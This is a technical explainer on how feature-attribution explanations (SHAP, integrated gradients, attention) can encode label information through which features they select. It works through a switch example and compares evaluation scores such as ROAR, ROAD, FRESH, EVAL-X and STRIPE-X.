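Suppose the baseline for integrated gradients is (½, ½, ½), where the output is 0.5. Along the path to the input (1, 0, 1), the slope for a is 0.8c, which rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and averages 0.6. Since a increases by 0.5, its score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The average slopes for b and c are 0.2 and 0.4, so their scores are −0.10 and 0.20. These match the SHAP scores, and the two methods also agree on the other seven inputs.

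This agreement follows from a general result in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), which proved that integrating along a straight line and averaging over orders always give the same scores if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and separate functions of each variable. The link goes back to a theorem by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, restated in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that expresses a Shapley value as an integral of the slope of a multilinear function along a diagonal.

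The result depends on both the baseline and the function. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), at least two bits tie for the top score on six of the eight inputs, so the top feature depends on how the software breaks ties. A neural network could also match all eight probabilities but behave quite differently between those inputs, which would change its gradients but not its SHAP scores.

The plain gradient of f has a size of 0.8 for the copied bit, 0 for the other bit, and 0.8 for c if a and b differ. At (1, 0, 1), a and c therefore tie for first place. If c is 0 instead, b and c tie. Keeping the top feature leads to encoding no matter how the software breaks these ties. The gradient for a is zero whenever c = 0, so if a is marked, the user can infer that c = 1.

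### The choice of cut-off

The same SHAP scores can thus produce an encoding explanation or a non-encoding one, depending on how many features the user keeps. A threshold on the size of the scores has the same effect:

| Keep scores of at least | Marked when a = b | Marked when a ≠ b | Share of inputs with encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | copied bit | copied bit | 100% |
| 0.15 | copied bit | copied bit and c | 50% |
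| 0.05 | a and b | a, b and c | 0% |

Keeping more features can introduce encoding. Suppose a fourth fair bit g has a larger effect than the switch, so that g moves the label's probability up or down by 0.3 from 0.5, and the copied bit moves it by a further 0.1. The score of g is then always 0.3 in size, while the scores of a, b and c shrink to a quarter of their previous values. The top feature is g for every input, so an explanation that keeps only one feature can't encode. An explanation that keeps two features selects g and the copied bit, and it does encode. An explanation that keeps three doesn't.

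Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution, including the baseline, the path and how to represent missing features, and argue that researchers should report them. The cut-off isn't one of them, because it only matters once a user turns scores into a selection. But it can matter as much for encoding as any of the five, so an audit needs to test the explanation that users will see.

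*Don't be fooled*, by Jethani and colleagues, describes another problem with cut-offs. Suppose x_1 and x_2 together predict the label perfectly but are weak separately, while x_3 alone predicts it almost perfectly. The best single feature is x_3, and the best pair is x_1 and x_2. No ranking can give both answers, because its top two features must include its top feature. The highest-scoring features are therefore not necessarily the most predictive set of that size.

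### How much the selection reveals in real images

The switch example proves that standard methods can encode, but not that they often do. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, provide some evidence from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed attributions with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient), and three variants of each that combine results from many noisy copies of an image. They then trained a neural network to predict the class from the selections alone, without pixel values. For one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that received the full images.

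The selections therefore contain a great deal of information about the class. Encoding also requires the selection to add something to the marked values. In an example from Rong and colleagues, the label is the side of the image, left or right, that an object is on. A good method marks the object, so the position of the marked pixels reveals the label. But if those pixels visibly contain the object, a user already knows the label from the pixels and their location. Similarly, if the marked pixels in a photograph form the outline of a horse, their colours may show a horse too. The experiment shows that standard methods could pass on a lot of information through their selections, but it doesn't measure how much of this information is missing from the values.

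### An attention map that hides the switch

Many neural networks, including language models, use a mechanism called attention. One part of the input, the query, determines how much weight each part receives in the next step of the computation. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so users often read them as an attribution.

Puli and colleagues constructed a model that predicts as well as possible but whose attention map is meant to encode. The published version contains two slips. Its attention formula doesn't produce the stated weights, and whichever feature the label ignores is always zero. A marked value is then never zero, so it reveals the position of the switch, and the explanation doesn't encode after all. The construction works with some changes:

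- x_1 is 1 or 2 with equal probability, x_2 is −1 or −2 with equal probability, and x_3 is a switch equal to 1 or −1. All three are independent.
- If x_3 = 1, the label is 1 with probability σ(x_1). If x_3 = −1, the probability is σ(−x_2). The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability.
- The model uses x_3 as its only query and gives the three features attention scores of κx_3x_1, κx_3x_2 and 0, where κ is a large positive number. A softmax function then converts these scores into weights w_1, w_2 and w_3.
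- The model outputs σ(w_1x_1 − w_2x_2).

If x_3 = 1, the score of x_1 is positive and the score of x_2 is negative. With κ = 10, x_1 then gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the output is almost exactly σ(x_1), the correct probability. If x_3 = −1, the signs reverse and the model outputs σ(−x_2). The predictions become exact as κ grows.

A user who marks the feature with the highest attention weight sees x_1 when x_3 = 1 and x_2 otherwise, but never x_3. Given only that x_1 = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.77. This probability falls to 0.73 if x_1 is the marked feature and rises to 0.81 if x_2 is marked instead. The explanation encodes because the choice of feature changes the probability of the label even when the value of x_1 is known.

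The attention map correctly shows which feature the model passes to its output, but not why the model selects that feature. The selection depends on the query, which in this model is the control-flow feature, and attention weights describe only the features that the query attends to. The construction proves that a model can predict accurately and still have an encoding attention map. It doesn't establish how often this happens in trained language models, which combine many layers of attention.

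### Explaining one class at a time

Most attribution methods explain the output for one class. For a photograph that might show a dog or a cat, SHAP can produce one set of scores for "dog" and another for "cat". Jethani and colleagues call a method class-dependent if its scores change with the class. Class-dependent methods include SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Grad-CAM (which uses gradients at an internal layer of an image network).

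Someone therefore has to choose a class. *What is Missing?* (2026) notes that this is usually the predicted class or the correct one, and proposes computing attributions for other classes as well. Each usual choice has its own problem, which Jethani and colleagues describe in three lemmas.

The first lemma is that if a method explains the true label, the values of a few features can predict that label better than the full input does. This is the label leakage mentioned in the previous section. In the proof's example, x_1 is uniform between 0 and 1, x_2 is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability (x_1 + x_2)/2. The method marks x_1 when it supports the observed label and x_2 when it doesn't. If x_1 = 0.2 and the label is 1, the full input gives that label a probability of 0.35. The method marks only x_2, which alone gives the label a probability of 0.5.

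SHAP does the same in the switch example. Suppose a user computes scores for the true label and keeps the two highest, this time taking the sign into account. In the 90% of cases where the label follows the copied bit, the explanation is the same as before, and its values give the true label a probability of 0.9. In the other 10%, the label is the less likely one, so all the scores change sign. The copied bit now has the lowest score, so the explanation consists of c and the other bit. These values give the true label a probability of 0.5, while the full input gives 0.1. The average log-likelihood rises from −0.33 with all three bits to −0.16 with the explanation.

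Suppose a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, given the full discharge summary, which includes the phrase "pt denies chest pain". If the patient did return, an explanation of the true label could leave out "denies" because it is evidence against readmission. The remaining words mention chest pain, and based on them alone, the chance of readmission could appear to be 80%.

By the second lemma, a method that uses only the input can't produce such an improvement on average. Anyone with the full input could work out the explanation, so it can't contain more information about the label than the input does. This also covers methods that explain the predicted class, because the prediction is a function of the input.

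The third lemma says that an explanation of the predicted class can still make that class look too likely for some inputs. In the proof, x_1 is 1 with probability 0.8 and x_2 is 1 with probability 0.5. There are three classes. The first has a probability of 1 if x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, and 0.5 otherwise, so it is always the predicted class. The table adds exact SHAP scores for this class, which aren't part of the original proof, and shows the probability that a user would infer from the value of a single marked feature:

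| x_1 | x_2 | Share of inputs | True probability | SHAP scores of x_1, x_2 | Inferred from highest score | Inferred from largest score by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.025, −0.225 | 0.75 (x_1) | 0.5 (x_2) |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 1 | 0.075, 0.225 | 0.9 (x_2) | 0.9 (x_2) |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 | −0.1, −0.1 | 0.5 (tie) | 0.5 (tie) |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.5 | −0.3, 0.1 | 0.9 (x_2) | 0.5 (x_1) |

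The third lemma is a weak claim on its own, because almost any partial view of an input makes a class look too likely in some cases and too unlikely in others. If the explanation doesn't encode, these errors cancel out among all inputs with the same explanation. The first row is more worrying because the errors don't cancel out, which means the explanation encodes. If the user keeps only the feature with the highest score, "x_1 = 1" appears only when x_2 is also 1, so the user infers a probability of 0.75 every time, when the true one is 0.5.

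Ranking by size avoids the overstatement here because it keeps strong evidence against the predicted class. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, also point out that features with large negative scores are often highly relevant, and that a feature can get a negative score even if it supports the class. For example, if a network starts with equal raw outputs for "dog" and "cat", and a feature raises "dog" by 1 and "cat" by 2, the probability of "dog" falls from 50% to 27%. The feature then counts against "dog" even though it raised the "dog" output. Ranking by size still doesn't prevent encoding, as the switch example shows.

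### How label leakage differs from encoding

Label leakage can reveal even random flips in the label, whereas encoding can only pass on information that the input contains. In the SHAP example above, if a user sees a = 1 and c = 1 as the top two features for the true label, y must be 1, because the top two would have been b and c if the label had been flipped.

Label leakage can occur only when the explanation method has access to the true label. A new patient's true label is unknown, so leakage mainly affects studies of past cases and tests of explanation methods. But encoding can occur whenever a method selects features based on the whole input, including when it explains a prediction for a new patient.

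Explaining the same class for every input removes label leakage too, and Jethani and colleagues consider this useful for some purposes, such as finding the parts of a molecule that make it likely to stop bacteria from growing. But explaining the same class doesn't remove encoding. If a user always keeps the feature with the highest SHAP score for y = 1 in the switch example, the explanation marks c only when a and b are both 0. The probability that y = 1 is then 0.1, but given the value of c alone, it is 0.5.

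### Scoring features by the whole distribution

Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which don't choose a class at all. They look for features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to what they are given the full input. SHAP-KL does this by changing what the Shapley value divides among the features. Instead of the expected output for one class, the value of a set S is

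v(S) = −KL( q(y | x) ‖ q(y | x_S) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one distribution is from another. A feature therefore scores highly if knowing it brings the prediction closer to the full-input prediction, whichever class the feature supports. For example, the word "denies" would count as important because leaving it out makes readmission look too likely. A masked-input predictor supplies the probabilities. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output the same kind of scores in a single pass. REAL-X is also distribution-aware.

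SHAP-KL corrects the overstated predictions in the table above. For the input (1, 1), its scores are −0.03 for x_1 and 0.12 for x_2, and for (0, 0) they are 0.30 and −0.21. In both cases it highlights the feature whose value gives the correct probability, 0.5.

SHAP-KL doesn't solve the problem in the switch example. At (1, 1, 1), the SHAP-KL scores of a, b and c are 0.29, 0.10 and −0.02, and at (1, 0, 1) they are 0.34, −0.18 and 0.21. The copied bit, a, scores highest in both cases, and by symmetry the copied bit scores highest for every input, because it is the single feature that brings the prediction closest to the right one. Keeping only the top feature therefore produces the encoding explanation again. Taking the whole distribution into account prevents a method from hiding evidence against a class, but the user still can't see why the method chose a particular feature.

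### Results for ten methods on medical data

Jethani and colleagues compared three distribution-aware methods with seven class-dependent ones on three medical tasks. The tasks were detecting right bundle branch block, a conduction fault, in heart recordings (ECGs); grading eye disease in retinal photographs of diabetic patients; and predicting readmission within 30 days from hospital discharge summaries. For each method, they kept a growing share of the top features, from none to all, and measured how well a masked-input predictor could predict the label from their values. The score is the average log-likelihood over all shares, so values closer to zero are better.

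When the class-dependent methods explained the true label, many of them scored better with only some of the features than with the full input, on all three datasets. This could be label leakage, or the masked-input predictor could have been less accurate on full inputs. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL help distinguish these causes because they can't leak the label on average. SHAP-KL still scored slightly above the full input on the hospital text, as did FastSHAP-KL on the retinal images, so errors in the predictor must explain these cases. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full input by more, which suggests that leakage caused most of their excess.

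The next table shows the results when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. SHAP-S is a version of SHAP that uses a masked-input predictor instead of artificial inputs, and FastSHAP is its single-pass version.

| Method | Distribution-aware? | Heart recordings | Retinal images | Hospital text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | yes | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | yes | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
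| REAL-X | yes | −0.068 | −1.879 | n/a |
| SHAP | no | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | no | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | no | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | no | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Integrated gradients | no | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | no | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |
| Grad-CAM | no | −0.069 | −1.988 | n/a |

Distribution-aware methods did best on the heart recordings and the retinal images, but their lead over Grad-CAM on the heart recordings was well within the margin of error. On the hospital text, LIME and SHAP-S did best. SHAP-KL was close behind, with overlapping confidence intervals, while FastSHAP-KL was clearly worse. Neither REAL-X nor Grad-CAM has a result on the hospital text, because REAL-X's training failed and Grad-CAM works only with convolutional networks.

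The comparison between SHAP-S and SHAP-KL is the most informative, because the two differ only in the quantity whose Shapley values they compute. SHAP-KL did better than SHAP-S on the heart recordings and the retinal images and slightly worse on the text. On CIFAR-10, which Jethani and colleagues added as a further test, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461. SHAP-KL took about as long to run as SHAP.

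The retinal results need some caution because five of the ten methods scored worse than a uniform prediction. The test images were evenly divided among five grades, so giving each grade a probability of 20% would score −1.61. Puli and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where a poorly estimated predictor made small selections look better than the full input.

In theory, the best possible method by this score is distribution-aware. Existing distribution-aware methods don't optimise the score directly, which may be why other methods can outscore them. Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods for explaining true labels, but for predicted labels they advise users to test the candidate methods on their own data.

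## Why common evaluation scores miss encoding

Users need a score to compare explanation methods on their own data. Most scores measure predictive power, on the assumption that features that matter for a label should help predict it. Some scores hide the marked features and measure how much harder the label becomes to predict. Others keep only the marked features and measure how well a model can still predict the label.

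A score of this kind can reward encoding if it gives credit for information in the selection. Puli and colleagues define two levels of sensitivity to the problem:

- A score is a weak detector if the explanations with the best possible score are all non-encoding.
- It is a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

Weak detection is useful to someone who can search for the best explanation without restrictions, because the highest-scoring explanation won't encode. It guarantees nothing about lower-scoring explanations, which include nearly all explanations in practice. Strong detection is much harder to achieve. A strong detector has to rank a useless but non-encoding method, such as marking hair colour for every patient, above a method that marks informative features and encodes only slightly. A score that isn't a weak detector can't be a strong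 one, because it gives its best score to an encoding explanation, which no non-encoding explanation can then outscore.

### Removing the marked features

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their attribution scores and replaces a chosen share of the top pixels with the average colour. A new network then trains from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy earns the attribution a better score, because the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image lacks.

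An older test that needs less computation blanked out the top pixels and ran the original network again. But a network may fail on altered images simply because it has never seen anything like them. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network still reached 63.5%.

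Under ROAR, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is different from the one the attributions explained. They also note that when information is redundant, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed.

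Encoding is a separate problem, as the switch example shows. One rule in that example marks the copied bit, which is a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Removing the marked bit leaves c and the bit that the label ignores. A model retrained on these two bits can only guess, like the complement predictor described earlier, and its average log-likelihood is −0.69. No explanation can make the label harder to predict than that, so the rule gets the best possible ROAR score even though it encodes. Puli and colleagues therefore conclude that ROAR isn't even a weak detector of encoding.

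The non-encoding explanation, which marks both the copied bit and c, gets the same score, so a user who prefers the shorter explanation when scores are equal would choose the one that encodes.

Puli and colleagues also tested ROAR on composite images of the kind described earlier, where the colour on the left decides which of two animal photographs on the right determines the label. The table shows the average loss (the log-likelihood with its sign reversed) of a model trained on what remains after removal, so higher is better for the explanation:

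| Marked part of the image | Encoding? | ROAR score |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and the photograph that determines the label | no | 0.69 |
| Only the photograph that determines the label | yes | 0.69 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction from the full image | yes | 0.69 |
| Always the bottom photograph | no | 0.59 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | yes | 0.51 |

Two of the encoding explanations tie for first place. The position code in the last row scores badly because each image has an upper and a lower patch of the same colour, and the code marks only one of them. The other patch and both photographs remain, and together they determine the label.

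### Information in the shape of the gaps

Rong and colleagues separate what a retrained network can learn from the remaining pixels from what it can learn from the gaps:

I(x′; y) = I(x′; y | M) + I(M; y) − I(M; y | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, M is the mask that records which pixels are missing, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the last subtracts any of the mask's information that the altered image doesn't reveal. If every missing pixel has the same recognisable colour, the altered image reveals the whole mask, so the last term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

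This can penalise a good method. In the earlier example, the label is the side of the image that an object is on, and a good attribution marks the object. After ROAR removes the object, the new network can still predict the label perfectly from the position of the gap, so the attribution gets a very poor score. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this as a spurious correlation between mask and label, which prevents the test from measuring how much information the image has lost.

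Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Some neighbours may be missing too, so ROAD finds all the missing values together by solving a system of linear equations.

This made the rankings of explanation methods much more consistent. With a fixed fill colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight methods, with a correlation of −0.01. The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other, so ROAD skips retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

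A less visible mask doesn't solve the problem in the switch example, though. If the rule marks the copied bit, the gap reveals c, but c alone carries no information about the label. The mask term I(M; y) is already zero, so a better fill can't reduce it. If a fresh coin flip replaces the marked bit to hide the gap, a retrained model receives the coin flip, the uncopied bit, and c. It still can't do better than chance, so the encoding rule keeps its top score.

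Both tests also tend to give smoother masks better scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps without using the image or the model, so the blurring couldn't add information about the model to the maps. Yet two ways of blurring improved the average ROAR result in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the average ROAD result in 76 and 78. Some of the differences were small, and the comparisons share datasets and methods, so they aren't 81 independent tests.

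A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered missing ones but not for a large missing block. In a test on bird photographs where pixels were chosen independently of the model, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area left it with 28%.

Song and colleagues also prove that a ROAR score can improve while a map loses all its information about the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two fair bits, and the map marks whichever bit is important to the model. Changing the map so that it always marks the first bit improves the score, since removing that bit destroys all information about the label. This improvement is reasonable if the aim is to explain the data, because the first bit determines the label, but it is wrong if the aim is to explain the model,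 which is how researchers usually use ROAR.

### Keeping only the marked text

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) introduces FRESH, a method for text. FRESH uses one model's importance scores to choose which passage to extract, then trains a separate classifier on the extracted passages alone. The score is that classifier's accuracy on new extracts.

Puli and colleagues instead describe FRESH as deleting the explanation and predicting the label from the remaining text, as ROAR does but without leaving gaps. This description is wrong, but the conclusion they draw from it, that FRESH gives its best score to the rule that marks the copied bit, still holds. In the switch example, the FRESH classifier receives only the bit that the label copies. It learns that the label matches this bit 90% of the time and reaches a log-likelihood of −0.33, as good as with the full input.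 FRESH therefore isn't a weak detector either. The original paper acknowledges that the method can't show why it selected a given passage, and in this example the reason is c.

An extractor can also encode its prediction in punctuation, because the classifier trains on the extractor's choices and can learn the code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an extractor that returns a full stop for every positive prediction and a comma for every negative one.

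Another widely used benchmark, *ERASER* (2019), collects text datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. Two of its scores use the original model without retraining. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its prediction when the words highlighted by the explanation are removed. Sufficiency compares the model's confidence given only those words with its confidence given the full text. Hsia and colleagues raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations for film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations on ordinary reviews.

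These scores would have trouble detecting encoding even if the model handled missing features perfectly. In the switch example, the model's confidence in its prediction is 0.9 with the full input and 0.7 with only the copied bit, so the encoding rule has a sufficiency of −0.2. A rule that always marks a doesn't encode, but its sufficiency is lower, at −0.3.

### EVAL-X and its guarantee

A predictor that had never trained on the extractor's choices would not be able to infer the label from the full stop and comma. EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced with REAL-X, applies this idea by using a masked-input predictor to predict the label from the marked values. In their comparison of trained selectors, the accuracies with a separate predictor are EVAL-X results.

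Puli and colleagues analyse a version that uses log-likelihood:

EVAL-X(e) = average of log q(y | x_v), where v = e(x)

The average runs over inputs and their labels. The formula uses the selection only to look up the right values, so any further information in the selection earns no credit. The next table compares this with the two retrained scores in the switch example. Each entry is an average log-likelihood, and the ROAR column assumes that the retrained model can see which bits are missing:

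| Rule | Encoding? | ROAR (lower is better) | FRESH (higher is better) | EVAL-X (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always mark c | no | −0.51 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always mark a | no | −0.51 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Mark the copied bit | yes | −0.69 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Mark c if y = 1 has probability 0.9, otherwise nothing | yes | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.69 |
| Mark the copied bit and c | no | −0.69 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
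| Mark all three bits | no | −0.69 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Only EVAL-X reserves its best score for non-encoding explanations. Puli and colleagues prove that this is true in general, so EVAL-X is a weak detector. The best possible score is the one that the full input achieves, and any other explanation falls short of it by

average over x of KL( q(y | x) ‖ q(y | x_v) )

This is the average divergence between the label probabilities given the full input and those given only the marked values. For the rule that marks the copied bit, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 for every input, so the divergence is about 0.12. This accounts for the gap between −0.33 and −0.44.

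A divergence is never negative, so the average can be zero only if the marked values are as informative about the label as the whole input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The selection is a function of the input, so it can't add information about the label to such values, and an explanation with the best score therefore can't encode.

The guarantee requires the explanation to contain everything that the input reveals about the label, and a photograph may have no short explanation like that. Users usually want short explanations, but the guarantee doesn't hold under a size limit. If a method may mark only one bit in the switch example, the encoding rule gets an EVAL-X score of −0.44, ahead of −0.61 for always marking a and −0.69 for always marking c. So EVAL-X isn't a strong detector. Puli and colleagues also prove that no other rule that marks a single bit can score higher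 than −0.44, so someone who optimises EVAL-X under this limit may well end up with an encoding explanation.

REAL-X does essentially that, because it trains its selector to maximise the same quantity. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a simulation of the switch example, it matched the encoding rule on at least 80% of inputs. On the composite images, with a limit of one patch, it always marked only the photograph that determined the label.

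### High scores for deliberate codes

Hsia and colleagues had argued a year earlier that EVAL-X fails at the task it was designed for. They built two encoding schemes for film reviews, using a classifier that was 92.5% accurate. Jethani and colleagues had suggested that encoding would show up as a sharp decline under EVAL-X, and Hsia and colleagues took "sharp" to mean more than 10%.

The first scheme predicts the label and then marks the words most typical of reviews with that label, compared with other reviews. With ten marked words, EVAL-X accuracy was 83.7%, just within the limit. With 100 words, it was 92.4%, almost the same as for the full review. The shortest explanations failed the test, with accuracy of 61.5% for one word and 77.6% for five.

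The second scheme targets the EVAL-X predictor. Someone with access to that predictor can mark any single word that makes it output the desired label, and the score will match the accuracy of the original classifier. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four similar predictors and chose words by majority vote, which gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.0% with 50 words and 91.0% with 100.

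These results do not contradict the proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector, because Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), while the proof concerns log-likelihood. In the switch example, a predictor given only the copied bit assigns the matching label a probability of 0.7, while one given all the inputs assigns it 0.9. Both choose the same label, so both are right 90% of the time, and the encoding rule reaches the best possible accuracy. AUROC doesn't detect the difference either, because it depends only on how the predictor ranks the inputs. Of the three scores, only log-likelihood is worse when the predictor assigns 0.7 instead of 0.9.

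Puli and colleagues found the same in their simulations, where several encoding explanations reached the best possible accuracy and AUROC. The original EVAL-X experiments by Jethani and colleagues, which also used these two measures, contain a similar case. In the first synthetic dataset, L2X usually left out the control-flow feature and REAL-X always selected it, yet their EVAL-X accuracies were 68.4% and 68.6%. L2X's accuracy with its own predictor was 67.1%, so accuracy did not fall when EVAL-X was used instead.

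The choice of measure explains how the first scheme could do so well. In the switch example, when the scheme can mark only one feature, it marks a bit that agrees with the predicted label. It gets the best possible accuracy, 90%, but a log-likelihood of only −0.44. Hsia and colleagues didn't report log-likelihood for film reviews, so it is unknown whether it would have exposed the scheme there. The proof also doesn't show how far below the best score an encoding explanation must fall, so it can't justify a cut-off such as 10%.

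The second scheme is harder to counter because it exploits errors in the trained predictor, while the proof assumes exact probabilities. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the label is 1 if exactly one of two fair bits is 1, and two further features are pure noise. Suppose a badly trained predictor gives label 1 a probability of 1 when its only input is the first noise feature, and gives label 0 a probability of 1 when its only input is the second. A method can then compute the label from the two bits and mark whichever noise feature makes the predictor output that label. Its log-likelihood is 0, the best possible score, although the marked values carry no information about the label.

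Much smaller errors would also inflate the score. If the predictor gave a probability of 0.6 instead of 1 in each case, the same method would score −0.51, when two noise features should score −0.69. Jethani and colleagues found that their predictor performed about as well as separate models trained for each subset of features. This is reassuring about typical selections, but a method that searches for the predictor's mistakes makes unusual ones.

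Ordinary training error can also blur the comparison when nobody is trying to exploit it. In the composite images, the colour and the right photograph determine the label completely. If a predictor could always tell cats from dogs, the exact EVAL-X scores would be as follows, next to the scores that Puli and colleagues obtained with a trained network:

| Marked part of the image | Encoding? | Exact score | Score with trained network |
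|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the photograph that determines the label | no | 0 | −0.34 |
| Only the photograph that determines the label | yes | −0.29 | −0.41 |
| Always the bottom photograph | no | −0.56 | −0.61 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the best explanation's lead over the encoding one shrinks from 0.29 to 0.07. A somewhat worse predictor could plausibly have reversed their order.

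## STRIPE-X, a score that penalises encoding

EVAL-X neither rewards nor penalises extra information in a selection, so an encoding explanation can outscore a non-encoding one if the values it selects are more informative. Puli and colleagues address this by measuring the extra information separately and subtracting it from the EVAL-X score.

### Measuring what the selection adds

Their measure, ENCODE-METER, follows from the definition of encoding. A method encodes if the label y and the selection indicator E_v are dependent given the marked values. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, so it turns this yes-or-no condition into an amount:

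ENCODE-METER(e) = average over explanations (v, x_v) of I(E_v; y | x_v)

For each explanation, the calculation covers every input with the same values x_v, including inputs for which the method chose something other than v. The mutual information measures how much learning whether the method chose v reduces uncertainty about the label, on average. Puli and colleagues prove that ENCODE-METER is zero if and only if the method is non-encoding.

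In the switch example, the rule that marks the copied bit marks a for half of the inputs with a = 1. In that half, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 and its entropy is 0.325 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). In the other half, the probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693, so the average entropy is 0.509. The label's entropy over all inputs with a = 1 is 0.611, so knowing whether the rule marks a removes 0.102 nats of uncertainty about the label. The other three explanations give the same result by symmetry, so ENCODE-METER is 0.102 for the whole rule.

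The full score is called STRIPE-X, short for "strongly information-penalized evaluator":

STRIPE-X(e) = EVAL-X(e) − α × ENCODE-METER(e)

The number α sets the size of the penalty. Puli and colleagues use α = 20 in all their experiments, which gives these exact scores in the switch example:

| Rule | Encoding? | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the copied bit and c | no | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
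| Always mark a | no | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always mark c | no | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Mark the copied bit | yes | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Mark c if y = 1 has probability 0.9, otherwise nothing | yes | −0.69 | 0.368 | −8.05 |

The rule that marks the copied bit scored above two of the three non-encoding rules under EVAL-X, but it scores below all three under STRIPE-X. An α of about 2.5 would have been enough to bring its score below −0.69.

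### How large the penalty has to be

The figure of −0.69 is a floor for non-encoding explanations in this example. If an explanation doesn't encode, its ENCODE-METER is zero and its values predict the label as well as the whole explanation does. Its STRIPE-X score is then

−H(y) + I(y; explanation)

where H(y) is the entropy of the label before anyone sees the input. Mutual information is never negative, so the score is at least −H(y), which is −0.69 for a balanced two-way label.

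Encoding explanations have a ceiling instead. No EVAL-X score can exceed that of the full input, −H(y | x), so an encoding explanation scores at most −H(y | x) − α × ENCODE-METER. This ceiling lies below the floor when

α > I(y; x) / ENCODE-METER(e)

because I(y; x) is the difference between the two entropies. For the rule that marks the copied bit, the formula gives 0.368 / 0.102, or about 3.6. That is more than the 2.5 actually needed, because the proof assumes the best possible EVAL-X score.

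Puli and colleagues conclude that STRIPE-X is a strong detector, but their theorem proves less than their definition requires. The definition requires one score that ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. The theorem proves that, given one explanation of each kind, some α is large enough to rank the two correctly. As the formula shows, this α depends on the encoding explanation and grows as the encoding gets slighter.

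A single α does work for every encoding rule if the number of possible inputs is finite. The switch example has eight inputs and eight possible selections for each, which makes about 17 million rules. One of the encoding rules among them must have the smallest ENCODE-METER value, and an α large enough for that rule is large enough for the others.

But the α this requires can be well above 20. Consider a rule that marks all three bits for every input except (1, 1, 1), where it marks only a. A user who sees "a = 1" alone can infer the other two bits, so the rule encodes on one input in eight. Its ENCODE-METER is 0.0046 and its EVAL-X score is −0.34. With α = 20, its STRIPE-X score is −0.43, which is higher than the score for always marking a. The rule falls below the floor only when α exceeds about 77, so STRIPE-X with α = 20 isn't a strong detector even in the switch example.

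With continuous features, there may be no sufficient α. Suppose the switch example has another feature u, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to everything else. A method marks both the copied bit and c, except when u is below a small number ε, where it marks only the copied bit. The required α is about 590 when ε is 0.1 and about 63,000 when ε is 0.01, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

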